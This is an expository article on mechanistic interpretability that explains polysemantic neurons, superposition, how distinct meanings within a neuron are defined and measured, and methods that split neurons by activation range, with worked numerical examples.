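# How a neural network's neurons are split into smaller units with distinct meanings

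## Why one neuron can carry several meanings

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units called neurons. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them, and nobody specifies in advance what each neuron should respond to. Researchers studying how a trained network produces its outputs have often started with single neurons, and many of the neurons they examined respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several families of methods now try to separate the behaviour of such a neuron into smaller units that each have one meaning. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations behind a network's behaviour.

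### One output, many possible causes

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, or activation. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

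In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has a pre-activation of 0.666, and its activation is the same. Another neuron, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a pre-activation of about −3.02, so its activation is zero. In image networks, the equivalent of a neuron is a channel, which applies the same small set of weights across the image to produce a map with one activation per position. Some researchers reserve the word "neuron" for a single position in that map.

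A neuron loses information when it adds up its inputs. Suppose a toy neuron has four inputs, from earlier units that respond to fur, a snout, strings and varnish. All four weights are 1 and there is no bias. An image patch showing a dog produces the inputs (2, 1, 0, 0), and one showing a violin produces (0, 0, 1, 2). Both give an activation of 3. So do the inputs (1, 1, 1, 0), which match no particular object. Neither a researcher nor the next layer can determine what was in the picture from the 3 alone.

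Researchers often study a neuron through ablation, which means removing or weakening part of a network, typically by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. Feucht and Bau describe two such experiments. In a network that classifies scenes, zeroing one unit that corresponds to snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, zeroing twenty units that seemed to correspond to trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. These results are easy to interpret when each unit has one meaning, but ablating the toy neuron would harm recognition of both dogs and violins. Ablating one of its inputs is more informative. Without the fur unit, the neuron outputs 1 for the dog patch and still outputs 3 for the violin patch.

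### Neurons that mix unrelated things

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition. They call a neuron polysemantic only if inputs containing either of two distinct concepts produce a large activation and intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with each concept. The older reports rely mostly on which images excite a neuron and do not test whether such interventions change behaviour.

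*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports finding no mention in machine learning of neurons with several meanings before 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues described "multifaceted" neurons that fire for many types of feature. Their supplementary material includes one that fires for unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the general idea back to theoretical work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

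The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that this neuron, numbered 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was responding to something these share, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared shape. A 2017 article on the technique had already shown a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and had concluded that neurons may not be the right units of meaning.

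Neurons with several meanings are a practical obstacle to explaining a network because explanations rely on the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which can't be considered separately.

Language models have polysemantic neurons too, although the evidence there needs more care. In 2020 Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, one of several such results listed in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that were most active for each class of text, and found that the sets for favourable and unfavourable IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets of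 that size would overlap by about 30%, so chance doesn't explain the result. But the two kinds of review have a great deal in common, and a neuron that is active for both may simply track what they share. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that excite a neuron may also share a word form. A neuron that fires for river banks and for savings banks could be responding to the word "bank" rather than representing two separate concepts.

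### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features in a layer than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues used the term superposition for a pattern they found in InceptionV1. One of its middle layers contains a car neuron, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. In the next layer, which has no pure car neuron, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, the mixing is unlikely to come from an inability to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves neurons, and that a later layer can still work out which one is present as long as cars and dogs do not appear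 together.

A small geometric example shows how that is possible. The activations of two neurons define a point in a plane, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that plane. Only two directions can be perpendicular, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, fit in three by setting them at 120° to each other. In coordinates, feature A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron now changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so both are polysemantic. To read a feature back, one multiplies the two activations by that feature's own coordinates, adds the products, and applies ReLU. (The two neurons themselves have no nonlinear function in this example, so their activations can be negative.)

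| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activations of the two neurons | Readouts for A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the unwanted readouts are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the feature is recovered exactly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish them from an empty input. How accurately the features can be recovered therefore depends on how often they occur together.

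Shi and colleagues quantify this in an even smaller case, where two features share one neuron. One feature raises the neuron's activation by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. If the neuron represented only one of the features, the average squared error would be *p*. When the features share the neuron, errors occur only if both are present, which happens with probability *p*². Both readouts are then wrong, so the average squared error is 2*p*². Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature appears in one input in a hundred, the error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with it. If the two features never occur together, sharing causes no error.

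Training finds such arrangements, at least in small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of feature values *x* into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then rebuild the list as ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*). Each column of the matrix *W* is one feature's direction, and *b* is a list of biases. In one experiment, the network had five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When all features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because every overlap between directions added to the error. With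 the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is present, and a negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps.

Whether a feature shares a dimension depends on its importance as well as its rarity. In a related model, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the most important features each get their own dimension, less important ones share, and the least important are not represented. Frequent features are poor candidates for sharing because they are more often active at the same time as other features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that they may need directions that overlap less with others.

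Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which leaves far more room than a plane does. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. It is less certain whether large language models use that room the way the toy networks do. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

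### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has as many neurons as features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features point along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's activation then depends on both features. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes by 45° gives one feature per axis. Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish polysemanticity, which depends on the choice of axes, from superposition, which depends on the angles between features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes the same point.

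According to Elhage and colleagues, the nonlinear function gives features some tendency to line up with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes special. Other parts of a network lack such a function, including the residual stream of a language model, which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In the residual stream, any set of axes is as good as any other, so a feature would match a single coordinate only by luck.

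A neuron can also acquire several meanings by chance at the start of training. The initial weights are random, and training strengthens whatever slight match a neuron happens to have with a useful feature. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed with theory and experiments that one neuron can happen to be the best starting match for two unrelated features, and that training may then reinforce both. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and it can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. With n neurons, any two features have a one-in-n chance of sharing the same best match. A network with 256 features and 4,096 neurons has 32,640 pairs of features, so about eight pairs should start out on the same neuron, even though giving each feature its own neuron would leave fifteen neurons in sixteen unused. Some of these overlaps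 can last because they do no damage. If the two features push the neuron in opposite directions and rarely occur together, a ReLU readout separates them, as in the one-neuron case above. Features that often occurred together would cause errors, and training would presumably separate them. Lecomte and colleagues present their mechanism as an addition to superposition, and both may well operate in the same network.

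The right way to split neurons depends on why they carry several meanings. If the only cause is that features don't line up with individual neurons, a layer has at most as many features as neurons, and a change of coordinates will find them. Under superposition, the layer has more features than neurons, and separating them requires a further assumption, usually that only a few are present at once.

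### Starting from measurements or from a concept

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for meaning inside a network. In the top-down approach, researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations, for instance whether a passage is in German. If the probe can read only one neuron, training it also identifies the neuron that best matches the concept. In the bottom-up approach, which Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts using its own activations or weights, describe what each part does, and then test the description.

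Top-down methods work well for someone who knows what to look for, but they are a poor way to discover that a neuron has a second meaning. A researcher who tested the toy neuron for "dog" on photographs that included no violins would find an excellent dog neuron and have no reason to look further. The chosen concept may also be broader or narrower than the model's own features. Feucht and Bau give the example of a probe for text in capital letters. A small model might have one feature for it, while a large one could have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that many early probing studies, because they lacked proper controls, appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

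Bottom-up procedures don't require anyone to choose a concept in advance, but a person or another model must still interpret each unit they find, and may get it wrong. A unit may also have no obvious name. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for.

A bottom-up procedure can measure five things about a single neuron. The simplest is how strongly the neuron fires. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* separates meanings by ranges of activation, which would work if violins usually gave the toy neuron a 6 and dogs a 3, but fails when both give a 3. A researcher can also run a large collection of images through the network, keep the ones that excite the neuron, and group similar ones together. Another option is to measure how much each earlier unit contributed to the neuron's activation. This separates the two patches because their contributions, (2, 1, 0, 0) and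 (0, 0, 1, 2), differ in every entry even though they have the same sum.

The activity of other neurons in the layer can also show which meaning is present. If a neighbouring neuron gives 2 for the dog and 0 for the violin, the two neurons together give (3, 2) for the dog and (3, 0) for the violin. Sparse autoencoders use such patterns across thousands of neurons. They are auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few items of a learned dictionary. The weights can be examined without running any input, but they can be split in more than one way. The toy neuron's weights (1, 1, 1, 1) are the sum of a dog part, (1, 1, 0, 0), and a violin part, (0, 0, 1, 1), but they are also the sum of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which pair fur with strings and snout with varnish. A method that splits weights therefore needs another criterion for choosing where to cut.

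## What counts as a distinct meaning, and how it is measured

The toy neuron's weights can be split in two ways, and the split that separates dogs from violins looks right for two reasons. Dogs and violins are different things, and the network detects them with different units in earlier layers. Each reason gives a criterion for a distinct meaning. Two units differ in content if the inputs that excite them share no concept, and they differ in cause if different units in earlier layers drive them. The toy neuron has two meanings by both criteria, but a real neuron can have two by one criterion and only one by the other.

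### Content and cause

Applying the content criterion requires deciding what counts as a shared concept. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks has two meanings if a concept must be a word sense, but only one if a spelling can count as a concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures the influence of spelling and sense separately by comparing pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses with pairs that use different words for the same sense.

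Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn the cause criterion into a formula for image classifiers. They begin with channels that contribute noticeably to the network's scores for at least two classes of image. Such a channel may detect one thing that the classes share, such as the fur of two breeds of dog, or it may detect two unrelated things. To find out which, they measure how much each channel of the previous layer contributed to the channel's activation on an image. They multiply the earlier channel's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the later activation changes with the earlier one, and add up the products over the image. Averaging over all training images of a class *t* gives a list with one number per earlier channel, the average relevance vector ARV(*t*). The channel is γ-polysemantic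 for the classes *t*₁ and *t*₂ if

cos(ARV(*t*₁), ARV(*t*₂)) < γ,

where γ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. To get the cosine similarity of two lists, one multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have no contributor in common.

All the toy neuron's weights are 1, so its contributions equal its inputs. If every dog image gives (2, 1, 0, 0) and every violin image gives (0, 0, 1, 2), the cosine between the two vectors is (2×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0. The neuron is therefore γ-polysemantic for any positive γ. Two breeds of dog that give (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0) have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8, so they count as one meaning at Hesse and colleagues' threshold of 0.5.

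In real channels, the cosine is rarely exactly zero. Suppose the toy neuron also has an input for brown colouring, which contributes 2 for both dogs and violins. The cosine rises to 4/9, or 0.44, which is still below the 0.5 threshold, so the neuron counts as polysemantic. If brown contributes 3, the cosine is 9/14, or 0.64, and the neuron no longer counts as polysemantic, although dogs and violins are no more alike than before. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Hesse and colleagues found a channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its cosine is 0.47, which only just meets the definition, though the two classes are almost unrelated. The definition also relies on class labels, so it can't detect two meanings within one class. Hesse and colleagues expect their method to work better in later layers, where concepts are closer to whole classes.

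The two criteria can conflict. A neuron might respond to dogs seen from the front because of a snout unit and to dogs seen from behind because of a tail unit, which gives it two causes but one content. An upstream unit that already responds to both dogs and violins might also drive a later neuron. The contributions are then the same for both kinds of image, so the later neuron has one cause but two contents. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *PURE* that the upstream units can themselves be polysemantic. In their tests, though, images that an outside model placed close together also tended to have similar contributions, which suggests that the criteria often agree.

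The definition by Barez and colleagues includes a causal condition about a neuron's effect on the network's output. Neither criterion here covers that effect, so a neuron could meet both and still fail the causal condition.

### Several things with one meaning

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if the things are unrelated, such as dice and poetry. When researchers group the texts that excite a neuron, both kinds produce several clusters, so counting clusters doesn't tell them apart. Someone has to judge whether the clusters are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the definition subjective and leave a formal one to future work.

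Real neurons fall along a scale between those that respond to related things, such as different pieces of cutlery, and those that respond to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. Dreyer and colleagues split one neuron of an image classifier into a unit for lipstick and a unit for boar, which are clearly unrelated. Another split gave white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, which could be two meanings or one. Checking which upstream units activate a neuron doesn't settle such cases. A network may well detect prongs and blades with different upstream units, and a cutlery neuron would then have several causes, just like a neuron for dice and poetry.

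A better description can also show that apparently separate meanings are one. Gurnee and colleagues found a language-model neuron that picked out the titles of research papers almost perfectly in their test data. On a wider range of text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, so the neuron had one meaning, slightly broader than the original label. Another neuron seemed to respond to hockey players, but the individual words it responded to most strongly on average suggested that it was about Canada.

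### How finely to divide

If relatedness is a matter of degree, the number of meanings in a neuron may depend on how finely one distinguishes them. Many researchers nevertheless write as though there were one correct way to divide each network. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving networks "at their joints", and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* refers to ground-truth features. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues support this view in a simple case, because the researchers supplied five features and a method that found three or eight would be wrong.

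Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists explain an organism through its organs, its cells, or the mechanisms inside a cell, and none of these levels is more real than the others. The best level depends on what someone wants to explain or change. On this view, a form of explanatory pluralism, a division is good to the extent that it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. When researchers train a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A pluralist can accept both dictionaries as descriptions at different levels of detail, while someone who believes in a single true set of features has to explain which dictionary is wrong.

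Methods for splitting neurons differ in how they set the number of clusters. *PURE* mostly uses two per neuron. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) merges groups of examples until the remaining groups are more than 0.5 apart on its distance scale, and a smaller threshold would leave more groups. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, choose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and far from their neighbours. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm, which finds densely packed groups and infers their number from the data, though that number still depends partly on a setting for the smallest group that counts as a cluster.

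A neuron can be split into meanings in more than one acceptable way. A researcher may reasonably treat dogs as one meaning or divide them by breed, but a unit that pairs fur with strings wouldn't help anyone predict what the toy neuron does. The data can rule out many divisions without determining a single number of units.

The choice of resolution also affects comparisons between methods. Finer units usually look purer, because pictures of spaniels resemble each other more than pictures of dogs do. Bağcı and colleagues removed most of this advantage by giving each method eight units for every original one where the method allowed it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) avoids a fixed definition of monosemanticity, on the grounds that judgements of it depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and the level of detail. It compares groups of neurons under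 the same procedure.

### Meanings that people may not recognise

Definitions differ on whether a meaning must make sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most humans would recognise. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not anyone can describe it. They add that researchers have paid little attention to concepts that can't be described. Paulo and Belrose (2025) take a middle position in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They count a unit as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and so tell which inputs will activate it, even without being able to put it into words.

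The main argument against requiring familiar concepts is that nothing in training pushes a network towards human categories. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on past participles in certain grammatical roles. It may follow a consistent rule that has no name in English grammar. Other neurons only partly match a familiar concept. A neuron for French text also fires on French names in other languages, and many neurons for programming code do not fire on code comments. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the features in well-known demonstrations may be unrepresentative, and that showing a feature matches a human concept requires evidence about its role in the computation as well as a fitting description.

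The human standard is also worth keeping because it limits what counts as a concept. If any set of inputs can be a concept, then "dogs or violins" is a concept, the toy neuron has a single meaning, and no neuron is polysemantic. A definition without the human standard therefore needs another limit. The cause criterion could provide one, because it separates the dog and violin patches without requiring a name for either. The word "reusable" in Barez and colleagues' definition could too, because a network that processes dogs and violins separately elsewhere is not reusing their combination.

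Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use it for individual neurons, directions in a layer's activations and nodes in a circuit. Williams and colleagues recommend separating the vehicle of a representation (the part of the network that carries information) from its content (what the information is about). A procedure can find a vehicle before anyone knows its content, and that content may be something nobody recognises. Most measures of monosemanticity assess content, and most of them rely on a person or another trained model.

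### Measures that start from the activations

Bağcı and colleagues point out that a unit matches a concept only if inputs that strongly activate the unit share the concept and inputs with the concept activate the unit. Most measures test only the first condition.

One group of measures uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to images or texts so that similar items get similar lists. Dreyer and colleagues take the 100 images that activate a neuron most, crop each to the part that activates it, and embed the crops with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then sort the embeddings into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. If the average distance between images in different clusters is much larger than the average distance between images in the same cluster, the neuron probably has two meanings.

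The size of the difference matters because k-means returns two clusters even when the images don't form two groups. Four images at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line have an average distance of 1 within clusters and 9 between them, a difference of 8. Four evenly spaced images at 0, 1, 2 and 3 still give a difference of 1.

A coherence score averages the similarity of all pairs of images, without clustering them. The MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a large, varied set of images and gives more weight to those that activate the unit more strongly. The C-Score of Bağcı and colleagues uses only the top 100 images, and it takes its embeddings from the network under study, before any splitting, rather than from an outside model.

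Embeddings from an outside model may group images by properties that the network does not use, and Dreyer and colleagues state that they assume these embeddings reflect human judgement. The network's own embeddings avoid that problem, but they may place two different things close together only because the network does not distinguish them. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor an embedding model.

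Bağcı and colleagues also use three vision-language models to compare the images directly. Each model receives two grids, each showing the nine images that most strongly activate one unit, and picks the more coherent grid. The majority choice wins. The researchers repeat each comparison with the grids swapped, because position can bias a model's choice. The results rank the methods relative to each other, so a high rank shows only that a method's units look more coherent than those of the other methods.

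Intruder detection is the most direct test of whether a judge can see what a unit's inputs have in common. Paulo and Belrose applied it to latents, the items in a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary, but it also works for neurons. The judge sees four short texts that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the words that activate it are highlighted. Random words are highlighted in the intruder so that the highlighting doesn't give it away.

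Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges and found the intruder in 65% of trials across 56 latents from a small language model. One third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though the model tended to score latents lower. A test that needs less compute, because it replaces the judge with a small embedding model, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

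Intruder detection scores depend on how the trials are constructed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses intruder detection on a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The number of highlighted positions could differ between the intruder and the genuine examples. Choosing the intruder by this number alone was right 24% of the time, compared with 20% for chance and 34% for the judge. In 5.8% of trials, the supposed intruder also activated the latent, so there was no right answer. These trials mostly involved the latents that activate most often, including one for which 22 of 24 trials had the problem.

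### Measures that start from a concept

Researchers can also test whether inputs that contain a proposed concept activate the neuron. Ji and colleagues give the concept to an image generator and measure how often the resulting pictures activate the neuron strongly. In one image classifier, the pictures that activated one neuron most strongly suggested two concepts, a curly dense coat and a small round beard. Generated pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98% of the time, but pictures of small round beards did so only 26% of the time. The beards had probably appeared in the original pictures alongside what the neuron was detecting.

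The concept proposed for a neuron often fails to activate it. For one layer of ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues found that concepts proposed by six earlier methods activated their neurons in 45 to 58% of generated pictures on average. Their own method reached 86%, partly because it uses the same test to discard concepts that fail. The test depends on how well the image generator draws the concept. It also can't reveal a second meaning that nobody has proposed, so a neuron that responds to both dogs and violins would get a perfect score when tested only for dogs.

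A simulation score can detect a second meaning that a neuron's description leaves out, because it compares the description with the neuron's activations on every input in a dataset. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) computes this score for image networks. It describes a neuron by one or more concepts, each with a weight. A separate model estimates the probability that each concept is present in each test image, none of which were used to fit the description. The predicted activation for an image is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over all the test images, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

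Oikarinen and Weng use different models to write the description and to predict the activations. If one model did both, it could make the same mistake about a word's meaning in both steps, and a wrong description could score well. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the same correlation for neurons in language models.

Bağcı and colleagues restrict the description to a single concept, so the score measures monosemanticity. The average correlation is only 0.10 for the original neurons in the final layer of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. This may be because many of these neurons respond to several things, but a neuron could also score low if it had one meaning missing from the list of concepts, or if the model that predicts activations recognised the concept poorly.

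### How the measures compare

To see where the measures differ, suppose four neurons each fire on a tenth of all images, always at the same strength. The similarity between the embeddings of two images is 0.8 if they show the same kind of thing, 0.35 if they show different kinds of cutlery, and 0.2 if one shows a dog and the other a violin. Suppose also that intruder images are unrelated to anything the neuron fires on, and that the judge and the simulator never misidentify what an image shows.

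| What excites the neuron | Average similarity | Distance between clusters minus distance within | Intruder detection | Correlation with one concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.80 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Knives, forks and spoons equally | 0.50 | 0.30 | 100% if the judge thinks of cutlery, otherwise 56% | 1.00 for "cutlery", 0.56 for "fork" |
| Dogs and violins equally | 0.50 | 0.63 | 75% | 0.69 |
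| Dogs nine times in ten, otherwise violins | 0.69 | 0.63 | 85% | 0.94 |

Average similarity gives the cutlery neuron and the evenly mixed neuron the same score, so it can't distinguish a broad meaning from two narrow ones. The distance between clusters separates them, but there is no natural threshold between 0.30 and 0.63. Intruder detection and simulation count cutlery as one meaning only if the judge or the list of concepts already has a category for it. The measurements therefore involve subjective judgment, as Gurnee and colleagues admit their definition does.

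The evenly mixed neuron scores 75% because the judge has to guess in only half of the trials. In an eighth of trials, the four genuine images are all of one kind, so the intruder is obvious. In three eighths, there are two dogs and two violins, so the intruder is the only image without a partner. In the remaining half, the split is three to one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the lone dog or violin. A neuron with two unrelated meanings could score above the 65% average that people achieved on real latents, so a high score doesn't establish that a unit has only one meaning, though a low score is good evidence that it has no clear meaning.

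The measures also give conflicting results on real networks. Principal component analysis replaces a layer's neurons with perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. When Bağcı and colleagues applied it to DINOv2, the coherence score fell from 36% to 33%, which suggests the new units are slightly less monosemantic than the neurons. But the one-concept correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.14, and principal component analysis ranked fifth of twelve methods under the vision-language judges, ahead of the neurons in ninth. Bağcı and colleagues describe all these measures as proxies. None of them shows that the network uses a unit, and random baselines can score well on some of them.

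### Weak activations

Measures that use only the strongest activations leave out most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An image in the top 100 had about eight times the effect of a typical one, but there are far more weakly activating images. The cluster distances in *PURE* and the C-Score in *DUNE* both use 100 images per unit.

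A neuron's weak activations often have a different meaning from its strong ones. Oikarinen and Weng found a channel that responds to snow and skiing when it is highly active and to dog-like animals when it is less active. A coherence score computed from its top images could still be excellent, because those images would show only snow and skiing. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore counts a neuron as having a single meaning only if the concepts across its whole activation range are related. Ji and colleagues prefer to use strong activations, because weak ones can be hard to interpret and may be noise.

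Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that weak activations carry some meaning. When people and models looked for an intruder among weakly activating texts, their accuracy was up to 20% lower, but still clearly better than chance. In another experiment, all five texts activated the latent and only the strength differed. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, finding the odd one out would be guesswork, and accuracy would be about 20%. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one in 51% of trials. With four weak texts and one strong one, it did so in 13%.

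A latent's strong and weak activations can differ without the latent having two meanings, because it could represent a matter of degree, such as how angry a text is. Paulo and Belrose expected such latents to give similar results in both versions of the experiment. The results differed greatly, so the experiment gives no clear evidence of such latents.

Simulation scores include weak activations because they cover the whole dataset. The MonoSemanticity score also includes them but gives them little weight. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two basic checks of whether a score changes when correct inputs are removed from a concept's labels or incorrect ones are added. Scores that use only highly activating inputs fail the checks. If every top image shows a dog, "dog", "animal" and "photograph" all fit equally well, and only the remaining images can show which descriptions are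 too broad.

Even a measure that covers the whole dataset can miss a rare meaning. The neuron in the table that responds to violins one time in ten still has a correlation of 0.94 with "dog", and a rarer second meaning would lower the correlation even less. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that ruling out rare meanings may be the hardest part of showing that a neuron is monosemantic, because a random sample of text is unlikely to include a rare enough exception.

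Collecting more data does not help either if one then looks only at the strongest examples. In a sample of 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on many unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, the same neuron looked almost monosemantic, because 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

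## Splitting a neuron by how strongly it fires

The channel that responds to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones suggests a simple way to split a neuron. If each concept has its own band of activation, a researcher can identify the concept from the neuron's output alone. This works only if the bands are narrow and far enough apart.

### Bands for labelled concepts

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, test this idea with a method called NeuronLens. It starts from texts that people have already sorted into classes. The AG-News dataset, for example, contains news articles labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, and each label serves as a concept. To find a neuron's band for Sports, they run the Sports articles through the network, record the neuron's activation on each one, and compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The band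 is

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ],

where τ sets the width. They use τ = 2.5, which covers 98.8% of the activations if these follow a normal distribution. To erase the concept, NeuronLens sets the neuron to zero whenever its activation falls inside the band and otherwise leaves it alone. The usual alternative is to set the neuron to zero on every input.

NeuronLens is only partly bottom-up. It sets the edges of each band from measurements but takes the concepts from the labels, so it can't reveal a meaning that has no label.

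In these experiments, Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is not quite the sense used so far. There is less reason to expect a concept to line up with one of these coordinates. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, the activations for a given class are close to normally distributed in more than 90% of coordinates. That justifies describing them by a mean and a standard deviation, but it is weak evidence that a coordinate represents the class, because a sum of many small contributions tends to be normally distributed whatever it represents.

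### How far apart the bands must be

Each concept's band extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of its mean activation, so two bands with the same standard deviation σ are disjoint only if their means are more than 5σ apart. Suppose a neuron's activations average 1 for one concept and 2 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The first concept's band runs from −0.25 to 2.25, so it includes the second concept's mean and about 69% of its activations.

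| Distance between the means | Other concept's activations caught by the band | Activations on the correct side of a halfway cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 93% | 69% |
| 2σ | 69% | 84% |
| 3σ | 31% | 93% |
| 4σ | 7% | 98% |
| 5σ | 1% | 99% |

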